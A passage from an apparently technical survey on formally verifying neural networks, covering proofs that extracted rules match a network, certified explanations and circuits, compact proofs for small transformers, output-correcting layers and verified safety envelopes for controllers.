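That last gap is surprisingly large. If all the scores came from the same data and each formula was the best possible fit, about 85% of the network's squared error would have to follow a linear formula, and training normally removes errors that simple. The way the data were divided may have exaggerated the gap. Whether or not it did, a formula can miss the very part of a network's behaviour that makes the network accurate.

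A second experiment used California house prices. Eshbaugh trained the network on districts in the middle 80% of incomes and tested the formula on the rest. The formula's fidelity was about 0.65 for both middle and high incomes, but it predicted prices worse than the network for middle incomes and better for high incomes. For low incomes, fidelity fell to 0.289.

These stand-ins are linear formulas, but the same distinction applies to rulebooks. Even a rulebook equivalent to the network repeats every mistake the network makes. Proving a property about the world, such as that the system never underestimates a patient's risk, requires a further premise about how the network's answers relate to real patients.

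## Checking a rulebook against the network

A proof about a rulebook applies to the network only if the rules correctly describe the network's behavior. A verifier can check this one rule at a time.

### One rule as a verification query

A rule has the form "if the input is in A, then the output is in B". Specifications have the same form, so a verifier needs no special method for rules. It searches for an input in A whose output lies outside B, and if no such input exists, the rule is true of the network. The proof uses only the network's weights, so it holds whether the rule came from a decision tree, a faulty extraction program or a guess. The standard properties of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks are in effect rules written by hand.

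Consider the one-step staircase for the small network N, which agrees with N on 93.75% of the square:

- If x1 > 1/2, the input is high.
- If x2 > 3/4, the input is high.
- Otherwise, the input is not high.

The first rule, which is also in R, is true. The second is false, because N outputs 0.9 at (0.1, 0.8). The third applies when x1 ≤ 1/2 and x2 ≤ 3/4, and it fails at (0.4, 0.7), where N outputs 1.1.

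The counterexamples also suggest repairs. If the second rule applies only when x1 > 1/4 and x2 > 3/4, the inputs add up to more than 1, so the rule is true. If the third applies only when x1 ≤ 1/4 and x2 ≤ 3/4, it is also true. The repaired rules cover three quarters of the square and allow either answer on the rest, so proofs about them carry over to N by containment.

If every rule in a rulebook is true and the rules together determine the label of every input, the rulebook is equivalent to the network. Three queries are enough to prove that the rulebook "high if x1 > 1/2, high if x1 + x2 > 1, otherwise not high" is equivalent to N. For a decision tree, a verifier needs one query per leaf.

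Most of the rulebooks described earlier have at most a few thousand rules, so the number of queries is rarely the main obstacle, but individual queries can be very hard. A rule usually restricts a few inputs and leaves the others free, so many more neurons are unstable than in a robustness query, which confines every input to a narrow range. A short rule about a few pixels would probably be false, because it would also have to hold for images of static.

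### How hard the checks are

Wurm proves that checking rules against a ReLU network is co-NP-complete. A problem is in co-NP if every "no" answer has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly. The co-NP-complete problems are the hardest in this class, and they also include proving that a ReLU network meets an ordinary specification.

As in the hardness proof for ordinary verification, Wurm turns a 3-SAT formula into a network, but handles inputs between 0 and 1 differently. The network gives each input x a degree of truth, f(2x − 1), and a degree of falsehood, f(1 − 2x), where f replaces negative numbers with 0 and numbers above 1 with 1. At x = 0.7, for example, the degree of truth is 0.4 and the degree of falsehood is 0. The output reaches 1 only if every clause contains a literal with a positive degree. Rounding every input to 0 or 1 then gives an assignment that makes the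 formula true. The rule "if all inputs lie between 0 and 1, the output is below 1" therefore holds exactly when the formula has no solution.

This rule is about as simple as rules get, so the difficulty comes from the network. More complicated rules don't raise the worst-case difficulty. Wurm shows that the problem stays in co-NP for conditions on weighted sums and for "M of N" conditions. The list of ReLU phases described earlier, together with a list of the conditions that hold, is enough to show that such a rule fails.

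Consistency and exhaustiveness concern the rules alone, but Wurm proves that checking either one is co-NP-hard (at least as hard as every problem in co-NP) for all three main forms of rule. The proof for consistency uses one rule that requires the output to be 0 everywhere and others that require it to be 1 at every input of zeros and ones that satisfies a given formula. These rules contradict each other exactly when the formula has a solution. How much harder the problem could be is unknown, partly because the smallest network that obeys a set of rules might be very large.

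Consistent rules can still be false of the trained network, as one of the rules in R is. Wurm also proves that if gaps separate the rules' conditions and each conclusion permits at least one output, some ReLU network satisfies all the rules. The rules "if x1 < 0.1, the output is 7" and "if x1 > 0.9, the output is −3" are therefore consistent, yet both are false of N everywhere they apply. Checking each rule against the trained network is more useful than checking only that the rules are consistent, because if the network satisfies them all, they must also be consistent.

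### Why finitely many rules cannot fix a numerical output

An exhaustive set of true rules could replace the network. Wurm proves that this is almost never possible for networks that output numbers. If finitely many rules of the three main forms determine a ReLU network's output for every input, that output is always the same.

If the conclusions of a finite rulebook mention only the output, the rules can permit exactly one output for every input only when the ReLU network's output is constant. With k rules, there are at most 2^k combinations of conditions that an input can meet. Two inputs that meet exactly the same conditions are subject to the same restrictions, so if these permit only one output, the network must produce it for both. The network therefore has at most 2^k different outputs. But the output of a ReLU network changes continuously, so if it were 0 at one input and 2 at another,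 it would also take the infinitely many values in between.

Wurm reaches the same result by constructing a second network that matches the first everywhere except inside a small cube. At each point in the cube, the second network gives the output that the first gives at a nearby point. Both networks satisfy all the rules, so the rules do not determine a single function.

N outputs every number from 0 to 2, so no finite set of these rules can reproduce it exactly, but a finite set can approximate it closely. If we divide the square into 10,000 cells with sides of 0.01, N varies by at most 0.02 within each cell, so one true rule per cell can confine its output to an interval of that width. This error bound is enough to verify any property that holds with a small margin.

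The theorem does not apply to class labels, because a label can jump from "not high" to "high" with no value in between. This is why three rules can determine every label of N. Most extracted rulebooks give labels, so the theorem matters mainly for networks that output quantities, such as controllers.

Conclusions that mention the input also escape it:

- If x1 ≥ x2, the output is 2·x1.
- If x1 ≤ x2, the output is x1 + x2.

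Inputs that meet the same condition can now have different outputs, so the counting argument no longer applies. These two rules fully determine N, and a verifier can check both. Any ReLU network has a rulebook of this kind, though usually a very long one. Wurm leaves open whether adding monotonicity rules could also make a non-constant network's rulebook exhaustive.

### Rules about hidden neurons

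Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman (2025), in *Prophecy*, present a tool that infers rules and passes them to a verifier. The conditions of these rules concern neurons in a chosen layer instead of the network's inputs. For N, one such rule would be "if h1 > 1, the input is high", which is true because the output is h1 + h2 and h2 is never negative. Prophecy works as follows:

1. It runs the network on a data set and records the neurons in one layer, either as numbers or simply as on or off.
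2. It fits a decision tree that predicts the network's answer from these records.
3. It turns each path of the tree into a rule, provided that all the examples at the end of the path have the same answer.
4. It measures how well the rules do on new examples.
5. It passes the rule with the most supporting examples to the verifier Marabou, which checks for each of the other classes whether it could get a higher score.

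Prophecy finds the lowest and highest value of each pixel and neuron among the supporting examples and checks the rule only within those ranges, so it doesn't consider every input that meets the rule's condition. If this check fails, it sets the neuron values to those of a single example, and if that fails too, it also sets the pixels to that example's values. The last check covers one image whose answer is already known, so the process always ends with some kind of proof. How much users can rely on a proof therefore depends on which inputs it covers.

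Gopinath and colleagues demonstrate the tool on a small network for handwritten digits. One rule for the digit 5 covered 4,332 training images, and Marabou proved it in 15 seconds. This was probably an easy case. The rule requires neuron 5 in a layer of ten to be above 2,202 and eight of the other nine to be below 1,780. These neurons seem to be the scores of the ten digits. If so, the condition guarantees that 5 scores higher than eight of the other digits, and Marabou only had to check 9.

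A rule for the digit 2 used the on/off status of 15 neurons in the preceding layer and covered 917 images. In 20 minutes, Marabou proved that none of the digits 4 to 9 could outscore 2 in the region it checked, but it ran out of time on 0, 1 and 3.

Prophecy can infer rules from much larger models than it can verify. Gopinath and colleagues also applied it to a layer with 263,168 values in CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with captions. A rule for recognising CLIP's mistakes was right about all the training examples it covered, but only 36% of the new ones. They report no proofs for CLIP.

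A verifier can also use rules about a middle layer to split a long proof into two shorter ones. To prove that every input in A leads to an output in B, it can prove that every input in A produces a certain pattern in the middle layer, and then that the pattern always leads to an output in B. It can reuse the second proof for other properties that involve B.

In 2025, Wurm reported knowing of no earlier attempt to verify extracted rules. This is wrong as a general statement, because users of the original 2019 version of Prophecy could already check rules with a solver. The claim is more plausible if limited to rules about inputs, since Prophecy's rules concern hidden neurons, and the developers of traditional methods such as TREPAN and DeepRED evaluated their input rules by fidelity, not by proof. Wurm's theorems about the difficulty of checking rules are a separate contribution.

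### Explanations that come with a proof

Many popular explanation methods produce a rule for a single decision. Anchor, for example, looks for a few facts about an input that seem enough to produce the model's answer. LIME fits a simple formula near the input to find which features mattered most.

In *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019) formally checked heuristic explanations of boosted trees, which add up the scores of many small decision trees, rather than of neural networks. In one example, a model classified a pit viper as a reptile, and Anchor's explanation was that the animal had no hair, milk, teeth or fins. A toad in the same data set also has none of these, but the model classified it as an amphibian.

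Ignatiev and colleagues used a solver to check whether any possible input matched an explanation but got a different answer from the model. They did this for every distinct example in five data sets. The table shows how often the explanations failed, and their average number of conditions before and after the solver corrected them.

| Data set | LIME explanations that failed | Anchor explanations that failed | Conditions, Anchor | Conditions, corrected |
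|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 61.3% | 80.5% | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| Loans | 24.0% | 3.0% | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Rearrest, North Carolina | 94.1% | 99.4% | 3.3 | 6.0 |
| COMPAS | 71.9% | 84.4% | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| German credit | 85.3% | 99.7% | 2.2 | 9.0 |

A single counterexample is enough to fail an explanation in this test, even if the counterexample combines facts that never occur together in real life, and neither LIME nor Anchor guarantees that its explanations hold for all possible inputs. The percentages show that most of these explanations could not serve as premises in a proof, and that making them reliable often meant at least doubling their length. Because the test is so strict, the percentages don't measure how often the explanations mislead people.

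A logically sufficient explanation is a condition on the input that guarantees the model's answer. *Formally Explaining Neural Network Classification*, by Kolárik, Fedyukovich and colleagues, surveys ways to find one for a neural network. The simplest method fixes every feature at its actual value, then frees the features one at a time. After each step, a verifier checks whether the answer could change, and if it could, the method fixes that feature again. The features that remain fixed at the end form the explanation, and none of them can be dropped without losing the guarantee.

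N classifies the input (0.8, 0.2) as high. If x1 stays at 0.8 and x2 can take any value, N's output is at least 1.6, which is still high, so the explanation doesn't need x2. If x1 can vary too, the classification can change, so the explanation is "x1 = 0.8".

The input (0.4, 0.9) is also high, but neither feature can be free. With x1 = 0.4, the output falls to 0.8 when x2 is 0, and with x2 = 0.9, it falls to 0.9 when x1 is 0. The explanation must therefore fix both features, so it covers only one point. Explanations that use ranges, such as "x1 ≥ 0.3 and x2 ≥ 0.8", can cover more, and those that use weighted sums can cover more still. For this input, "x1 + x2 > 1" is sufficient and covers half the square.

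A solver can derive conditions like the last one from its own proof by Craig interpolation. The solver first proves that "the input is (0.4, 0.9)" conflicts with "N's output is at most 1". It then looks for a statement about the input alone that follows from the first statement and still conflicts with the second, such as "x1 + x2 > 1". Kolárik and colleagues note that such general conditions carry more information about the network but are often harder to read, especially with many features.

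Each sufficient explanation is a proved rule that holds wherever its condition does, even though the search for it began with one example. Collecting these explanations would produce a rulebook that the network never violates, provided the rulebook permits any answer where no rule applies. Building such a rulebook takes a lot of computation. The simple method needs one verifier query per feature, or 784 for a small picture of a digit, and the queries get harder as more pixels become free. Searching groups of features reduces the number of queries when the explanation is short.

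### Comparing two networks

Sometimes the stand-in is itself a neural network. Engineers often prune a network, deleting some of its weights to make it faster, and want to know whether it still behaves as before. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) presents VeryDiff, a verifier that checks this. It introduced differential zonotopes, which Athavale and colleagues later adapted for TwoSafe.

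Teuber and colleagues distinguish two kinds of equivalence. Two networks are ε-equivalent if their outputs never differ by more than ε, and top-1 equivalent if they always choose the same class. Deciding whether either holds is co-NP-complete for ReLU networks.

Like TwoSafe, VeryDiff tracks differences from layer to layer, but here the inputs are the same and the weights differ. At each layer, the difference between the weighted sums is

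W1·Δ + (W1 − W2)·y + (b1 − b2),

where Δ is the difference after the previous layer, y is the second network's value there, and W and b are the weights and constants of the two networks. If the weights are similar, the last two terms are small.

Suppose someone changes one weight in N from 1 to 0.9:

N′(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(0.9·x1 − x2).

The first hidden neuron is the same in both networks. The weighted sums of the second differ by 0.1·x1, which is between 0 and 0.1. A ReLU never enlarges or reverses a difference, so N exceeds N′ by at most 0.1 and is never below it. This bound is exact, since at (1, 0) N outputs 2 and N′ outputs 1.9.

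N and N′ are nevertheless not top-1 equivalent. At (0.51, 0), N outputs 1.02, which is high, and N′ outputs 0.969, which is not. Pruning almost always changes the label of some inputs near a class boundary, so top-1 equivalence rarely holds over a large region. Teuber and colleagues found that tracking the difference doesn't help prove top-1 equivalence. The first network's top class may lead by an arbitrarily small amount, so even a tight bound on the difference usually doesn't rule out a change of label.

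They therefore propose a weaker property, which requires the two networks to choose the same class only when the first is sufficiently confident. As in TwoSafe, the confidence threshold guarantees that the top score leads every other score by a minimum amount, about 2.2 for a 90% threshold. If the bounds show that pruning cannot eliminate this lead, the label stays the same.

The experiments compared VeryDiff with α,β-CROWN, the general verifier that later won the 2026 competition.

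| Networks | Property | Proved by VeryDiff | Proved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance | ε-equivalence | 150 | 121 |
| Handwritten digits | ε-equivalence | 352 | 175 |
| Particle classification at CERN | Same class above a confidence threshold | 77 | 18 |

VeryDiff was typically more than 300 times as fast as α,β-CROWN on the particle problems that both tools solved. For the digit networks, α,β-CROWN found 110 counterexamples, while VeryDiff found 62. Some of the particle proofs are also very weak, because for three networks neither tool could prove anything below a confidence of 99.99999%, and few inputs may reach that level.

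VeryDiff requires two networks with the same number of layers, and it loses much of its advantage when their weights differ greatly. It therefore works well for comparing a network with its pruned copy, but not with a decision tree, where it is more natural to check each leaf separately. According to Ladner and colleagues, the competition's new specification language can describe several networks at once, so organisers could include equivalence problems in a standard format.

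### Circuits with guarantees

Researchers who study the internal workings of networks often look for circuits, which are small parts of a network that seem to be responsible for a particular behaviour. To test a circuit, they fix everything outside it at constant values, such as zero or an average, and compare the outputs with those of the full network. The comparison usually covers only a sample of inputs.

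In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) compare a circuit with the full network using a proof instead of a sample. They join the two into one larger network with a shared input. A verifier then tries to prove that the two outputs stay within a set tolerance for every input in a small neighbourhood of the chosen images. The search for a circuit starts with the whole network and removes one component at a time, but only if the verifier can prove that the smaller circuit still meets the requirement.

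Hadad and colleagues compared this method with the same search based on sampled inputs. They ran both 100 times on each of four kinds of image, using α,β-CROWN as the verifier. The components were single neurons for the digits. For the other images, they were convolutional filters, which are groups of neurons that detect the same pattern across an image.

| Images | Components, sampled | Components, proved | Sampled circuits that met the requirement | Average time with proof |
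|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% | 50 minutes |
| Handwritten digits | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% | 17 minutes |
| Aircraft taxiing | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% | 3 minutes |

All the circuits from the new method met the requirement, because the search rejects any removal that the verifier cannot prove safe. Most of the sampled circuits failed on some input very close to the images used to find them, although adding one to three components usually prevented this. The sampled search took less than a second on average. The search with proofs took about 2,000 times as long for the digits, and the ratio was higher for the other images.

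The constants outside the circuit are another weak point, because a circuit that works with zeros there may fail with the values that the rest of the network produces. Hadad and colleagues therefore also required circuits to work for every combination of outside values that some input in the neighbourhood could cause. Between 33% and 63% of the circuits found with zeros or averages passed this test.

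The work also shows why "smallest circuit" needs a careful definition. Suppose a circuit has three components that output x2, x1 and x1, each either 0 or 1, and the final answer is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. The two copies of x1 cancel out, so the answer is always x2. Removing any single component changes the answer for some input, so the circuit looks as small as possible, but removing both copies of x1 together changes nothing. Hadad and colleagues prove that their search never returns a circuit that could still be shrunk in this way, provided that adding components to a valid circuit never makes it invalid. They also identify requirements for which this condition holds.

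A certified circuit identifies which parts of a network are enough for the network's behaviour near certain images. To turn it into a rulebook, someone still has to work out what those parts compute. The guarantees cover only small neighbourhoods around those images, and the method works only on networks that the verifier can handle.

### Compact proofs

Understanding how a network works can also make a proof about it much shorter. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* on 151 very small transformers, each with one layer and one attention head. Each model takes four whole numbers between 0 and 63 as input and should output the largest. The task has an exact specification, so a proof can address the model's accuracy, not just its agreement with a stand-in.

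Running a model on all of the roughly 16.8 million possible inputs gives its exact accuracy. The models' average accuracy was 99.92%, but testing each one took about 140 trillion arithmetic operations. Testing every input would soon become impossible for longer lists of numbers.

The researchers then examined how the models found the largest number. The attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the next smaller whole number, then copies whatever it attends to. The order of the inputs hardly matters. A proof that uses these facts can check the attention and copying steps separately. It needs to consider only lists with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. It assumes the worst case for everything else.

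| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Average accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check attention and copying separately | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use simplified descriptions of both steps | 2 million | 70.2% |

The second proof takes about four million times less computation than the first, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. The third shows how quickly the guarantee can weaken. In some other versions, cruder error bounds reduced it to almost zero.

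These proofs remain valid even if the researchers misunderstood the model. The method calculates a lower bound that holds for any model of this type, and a wrong interpretation only makes the bound lower.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs as a test of any account of how a network works, because a more faithful account gives a higher bound with less computation. It also cites two later papers that use the method, Wu et al. (2024) and Jaburi et al. (2025).

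The main obstacle is the part of a model that nobody can explain. Gross and colleagues call it structureless noise: small deviations from the simple description, with no pattern that a proof could use. In practice they mostly cancel out or have little effect, but a proof has to cover the case where they combine in the worst possible way. This worst-case error grows with every component the signal passes through, until the guaranteed accuracy is too low to be useful. That already happened with some of the shortest proofs for models with a single attention head, whereas GPT-2 has 144 heads.

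## Building the rules into the system

An extracted rulebook needs checking against the network only because the network makes the decisions. If the rules make the decisions, or limit what the network can do, a proof about the rules is also a proof about the deployed system. The four main ways to arrange this are to deploy the rulebook and discard the network, to train a network that people can read exactly as rules, to add a layer that corrects forbidden outputs, and to prove that the network always chooses from a set of safe actions.

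### Deploying the rules instead of the network

If the rulebook R is deployed in place of the small network N, the system meets the requirement that no input with x1 ≤ 1/2 is high, because its outputs come from R instead of N, which violated the requirement. Low fidelity to N could make the system less useful, but it couldn't invalidate the proof.

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, used this approach for networks that play games or control machines. Their method, VIPER, extracts a decision tree as follows:

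1. The network plays, and VIPER records each situation along with the network's action.
2. VIPER fits a decision tree to these records, giving a situation more weight if a bad action there would be costly. If the network's action leads to a total score of 10 and the worst action leads to 2, the weight is 8.
3. The tree plays, and VIPER records what the network would have done in each situation the tree reaches.
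4. VIPER adds these records to the old ones and fits a new tree. After many rounds, it keeps the best tree.

Letting the tree play matters because its mistakes can lead to situations the network would never have reached. The weights keep the tree small. On the Atari game Pong, VIPER needed 769 nodes for a perfect score, while a similar method without the weights needed 7,967.

The strongest proof concerns a simplified Pong, in which a paddle at the bottom of the screen must keep a bouncing ball in play. The network played perfectly in tests, and so did a tree with 31 nodes. The tree never loses if a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps, because the same argument applies after each return. The tree and the motion of the ball both consist of linear pieces, so a solver could check this condition directly.

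The solver found a counterexample. When the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it. The original network did not fail in this case, so the extraction had introduced the fault. Adding a node to the tree fixed the fault, and so did making the paddle slightly longer. After either repair, the solver proved in under five seconds that the tree never loses.

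Such a proof needs equations for how the game or machine behaves. Bastani and colleagues had none for the real Atari game, so they could check only the tree's robustness for that game. The tree's inputs are the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle, so a proof about the tree doesn't cover the software that finds them in the image.

Replacing the network can also lower performance. On a simulated running robot, a tree with 9,757 nodes scored 4,014 and the network scored 4,189. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that people cannot follow trees that large. Replacing the network therefore does not always make a system easier to understand.

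In *From MLPs to Logic*, Alsowail, Ho and Mackie (2026) replaced medical classifiers with rules extracted from them. Their network classified breast tumours with 94% accuracy, and the 14 rules extracted from it reached 89%. Deleting three of the rules raised the accuracy to 92%, but they had tried 469 deletions, so part of the gain may be luck. The deployed system cannot depart from its rules, which makes it easier to audit, but its diagnoses can still be wrong.

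### Networks that people can read exactly

Designers can also keep the network but restrict its structure so that a program can convert it into rules exactly. Benamira, Guérand and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Network-Based Rule Models with Truth Tables*, build networks from small filters. Each filter takes at most nine yes-or-no inputs and gives a yes-or-no answer. Nine inputs have only 2^9 = 512 combinations, so a program can run the filter on all of them and list the results in a truth table. This describes the filter completely, and a standard algorithm turns the table into a short equivalent rule. The network's last layer adds up the weights of the rules that hold.

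In one example, a filter with four inputs answers "yes" in only one of its 16 cases. Applied to census data, it becomes the rule "born in the UK, not born in the US, not married and did not go to university".

These truth-table networks matched or beat ordinary deep networks on four of five data sets. On the fifth, which concerned diabetes patients, they were 58.4% accurate, compared with 60.3% for the ordinary networks. Their rulebooks can be long. One that predicts income from census data had 288 rules and was 85.1% accurate, while a method that learns rules without a neural network reached 85.2% with only 16 rules. That method could not handle data with more than 20,000 inputs. On two tasks with data that large, the truth-table networks produced 1,064 and 9,472 rules.

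Rules taken straight from the truth tables match the network exactly, but Benamira and colleagues then shorten them. Nobody is born in both the UK and the US, so the rule above doesn't need to mention the US. The shorter rule gives a different answer only if a record wrongly lists both countries. The researchers also merge filters that nearly always give the same output. Together, these steps lowered the accuracy of a smaller census model from 84.6% to 84.2%, so some answers must have changed. A proof about the shortened rules is valid for a system that uses those rules, but not necessarily for the original network.

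Numerical inputs have to pass through thresholds first, such as "over 60" for age, so a network of this kind could only approximate the slanted edge of N's high region with a staircase. The network would sometimes be wrong, even though its rules would describe it exactly.

*Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* avoids thresholds by using a logic in which statements can have any degree of truth from 0 to 1:

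- not x = 1 − x
- x and y = max(0, x + y − 1)
- x or y = min(1, x + y)

A neuron can calculate these exactly if it limits its output to the range from 0 to 1, every weight is −1, 0 or 1, and the constant fits the weights. With p positive and n negative weights, the neuron computes "and" if the constant is 1 − p, and "or" if it is n. A negative weight applies "not" to its input. One of N's hidden neurons, ReLU(x1 − x2), happens to meet these conditions on the square of possible inputs. It has one positive weight, one negative weight and a constant of 0, so it computes "x1 and not x2".

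A neuron with three positive weights and a constant of −1 does not qualify. For yes-or-no inputs, its output is true when at least two of the three inputs are true, which is neither "and" nor "or". The extraction procedure replaces such a neuron with the closest combination of two-input connectives it can find. The extracted formula is therefore certain to match the network only if every neuron qualifies.

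Training rarely produces such a network. The paper compares three training methods on six small data sets, with ten runs of each, and reports only one formula that needed no approximation. That formula, for an artificial task called MONK-3, uses two features and correctly classifies 97.2% of the test examples. The same training method averaged only 71.4% on that task. On heart disease data, the three methods averaged between 57% and 61%, no better than labelling every test patient healthy. The paper also presents a heart disease formula with 85% accuracy, which is hard to reconcile with its table, where all ten runs of the same method scored 60%.

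### Layers that correct the output

A network of any size can satisfy a constraint if a final layer corrects its output. Suppose a network generates artificial patient records that include the lowest and highest haemoglobin levels measured for each patient. The records have to satisfy two constraints:

- lowest ≤ highest
- highest ≤ 20

Stoian and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Beyond the convexity assumption*, introduced a layer that corrects one number at a time. Before training, a program works out what the constraints require of the earlier numbers. Here they imply that the lowest level is at most 20, because otherwise no value for the highest level could satisfy both constraints. If the network outputs 22 for the lowest level and 18 for the highest, the layer works as follows:

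1. The lowest level has to be at most 20, so the layer changes 22 to 20.
2. The highest level now has to be at least 20 and at most 20, so the layer changes 18 to 20.

The corrected output is (20, 20). Stoian and Giunchiglia prove that their method always gives a valid output if the constraints can all hold at once. The method can also handle constraints that contain "or". For example, if a number has to be at most 3 or at least 7, the layer changes 4 to 3 and 6 to 7.

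They tested the layer with five generators on five real data sets. Without it, more than half of the records broke a constraint in 13 of the 25 combinations of generator and data set, and in five of those every record did. With the layer, no record broke a constraint. The corrected records were also usually more useful for training other models, with better results in 19 of 20 comparisons on the standard F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms.

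*HardNet* (2024) corrects all the numbers at once. For upper limits, it writes the constraints as A·y ≤ b, where y is the output, and returns

y − A⁺·ReLU(A·y − b),

where A⁺ is the pseudoinverse of the matrix A. The ReLU measures how far the output exceeds each limit, and A⁺ converts the excess into a change in y. In the haemoglobin example, the output exceeds the first limit by 4 and does not exceed the second, and the layer returns (18, 18). This satisfies both constraints, as (20, 20) does. If the patient's true levels were 13 and 15, both answers would be wrong.

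HardNet's formula requires the rows of A to be linearly independent, so there can be no more constraints than outputs. Later layers relax this or allow other kinds of constraint:

- *Pinet* (2025) handles any convex set of allowed outputs, meaning one that contains every point on the straight line between any two of its members.
- Zhao, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *CAffNet*, allow any number of linear constraints, and their layer also works in transformers.
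- Goertzen, Alim and colleagues (2026), in *HardNet++*, allow curved constraints. Their guarantee holds only up to a chosen tolerance and under certain regularity conditions.

A correct layer can still enforce a badly chosen constraint. *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning* (2026) applies HardNet's formula to a planner with 8,640 options and sets the probability of every uncertified option to zero. A separate method must determine which options to certify.

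Satisfying the constraints does not guarantee a correct answer either. A network using the layer described in *Casper* (2026) solved 66% of Sudoku boards, compared with 25% for the strongest alternative that could handle large problems. If each puzzle had only one solution, as Sudokus normally do, the wrong boards must have obeyed the rules but changed some of the given digits.

Correction sometimes lowers accuracy. Buleshnyi, Zombori and Benedikt (2026), in *Synthetic Neurosymbolic Task Generation with Controlled Constraint Complexity*, compared correction methods on artificial tasks. With yes-or-no outputs, a layer called CCN+ raised accuracy by 1.0 percentage point under loose constraints but lowered it by 1.6 points under stricter ones. A solver that finds the nearest valid output raised accuracy by 1.6 to 3.9 points on the same tasks. Stoian and Giunchiglia's layer increased the error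 on numerical outputs, and its preparation step did not finish in time under stricter constraints.

The most accurate method on the yes-or-no tasks was a network that was never given the constraints. It predicted the outputs one at a time, each based on the ones before, and broke the constraints on at most 1.1% of inputs in these tests. That may be good enough for many uses, but it does not guarantee that the constraints will hold. Buleshnyi and colleagues suggest adding the solver to this network.

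Another weakness of constraints on labels is that wrong labels can satisfy them. *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (2026) gives the example of a rule that a car can go forward if the light is green and the road is clear. If the network mistakes a red light for a green one, the output "green, clear, forward" satisfies the rule and the car drives through the red light. Training with constraints does not always prevent such mistakes because, as *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) explains, several ways of matching labels to things in the world may satisfy all the constraints.

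### Proving that a controller stays within safe limits

A machine that runs for hours must stay safe throughout, and a guarantee about each output may not imply that it will. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) combines two proofs to establish safety for unlimited time. One is about the physics and uses differential dynamic logic, a logic for reasoning about programs that control continuously changing systems. The other is about the network and uses a neural network verifier.

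Their running example is a car approaching another car that drives at constant speed. The method works as follows:

1. Engineers define an envelope, which is a rule that states the allowed accelerations in each situation. Full braking is always allowed, and other choices are allowed only if they leave enough room to brake later.
2. Using a theorem prover, they prove that a car that obeys the envelope never hits the car in front, however long the trip. The proof relies on an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every allowed action preserves.
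3. A program turns the envelope into a specification for the network. In every situation that satisfies the invariant, the network has to choose an allowed acceleration.
4. A verifier checks this specification. If it holds, the proof about the envelope also applies to the car with the network in control.

Suppose the car is closing the gap at 10 metres per second, can brake at 5 metres per second squared, and makes a new decision every second. It needs 10²/(2·5) = 10 metres to stop closing the gap, so a suitable invariant is that the gap is always larger than 10 metres. If the gap is 25 metres, the car can coast for a second, which leaves 15 metres. The envelope then rules out coasting for another second, because that would leave only 5.

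The verifier only has to consider one decision at a time, because the proof about the envelope already covers what happens over time. Containment links the two proofs, as with the cautious rulebook C. The envelope allows several actions, and the safety proof holds whichever one the network chooses.

The braking distance depends on the square of the speed, but most verifiers accept only linear conditions. Teuber and colleagues therefore approximate the curves with straight lines, run an existing verifier and check any counterexamples against the exact conditions. They prove that this procedure is sound and complete for networks made of linear pieces.

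Teuber and colleagues applied the method to eight aircraft collision-avoidance networks, each with 270 ReLUs, that advise pilots to climb or descend. For cases where the other aircraft flies level, they proved two of the networks safe, in about 20 minutes each, and found the other six unsafe. In one case, an unsafe network advised the pilot to climb and then reversed its advice, which led to a near collision six seconds later. The two proofs do not cover "clear of conflict" advice, and the researchers found counterexamples for both of these networks when the other aircraft was not flying level.

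In another experiment, a network steered an airship very well on average in tests, but verification showed that unlikely gusts of wind could make it unsafe in large parts of the input space.

The same envelope can protect a network that is too large to verify. A monitor checks each action while the system is running and replaces any forbidden action with a safe one, such as full braking. The safety proof then applies to the network and monitor together, but the car may brake more often than a good driver would.

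### Comparing the guarantees

| Design | What the proof guarantees | What it is about | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed rulebook | Any property proved of the rules | The rulebook, which has replaced the network | For physical safety, the equations of motion and the measurements are right |
| Readable network | The rules and the network agree on every input | The trained network | Every part has the required form, and nobody has shortened the rules |
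| Output layer | Every output satisfies the listed constraints | The network together with the layer | The constraints can all hold at once and suit the layer |
| Safety envelope | The system stays safe for unlimited time | The network in control of the modelled system | The physical model and measurements are right, and the system starts in a safe state |

Like other proofs about networks, these also depend on how closely the computer's arithmetic follows the mathematics.

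A readable network's rules may still contain an error, so someone has to prove the property that matters. An output layer guarantees a property directly, even for very large networks, because nobody has to analyse their weights. But a property of single outputs implies physical safety only if someone has also proved something about the physics, as Teuber and colleagues did for the envelope and Bastani and colleagues did for simplified Pong.

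### What if nobody can write the rules down?

These methods can be useful even for problems that people could not have solved with ordinary rules, because the rules a person has to write can be much simpler than the system's behaviour. Bastani and colleagues did not write the 31-node Pong tree by hand. They only had to define losing and describe how the ball moves. Similarly, the envelope for the car does not specify how to drive comfortably or save fuel. The network can learn that from experience, as long as it stays within the envelope.

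The objection is much stronger when people can state a rule but cannot define its terms. A symbolic layer can make a car stop whenever the network classifies a light as red, and a verifier can prove that it always will. But detecting the light still depends on a trained network, which has the same specification problem as any other image classifier.

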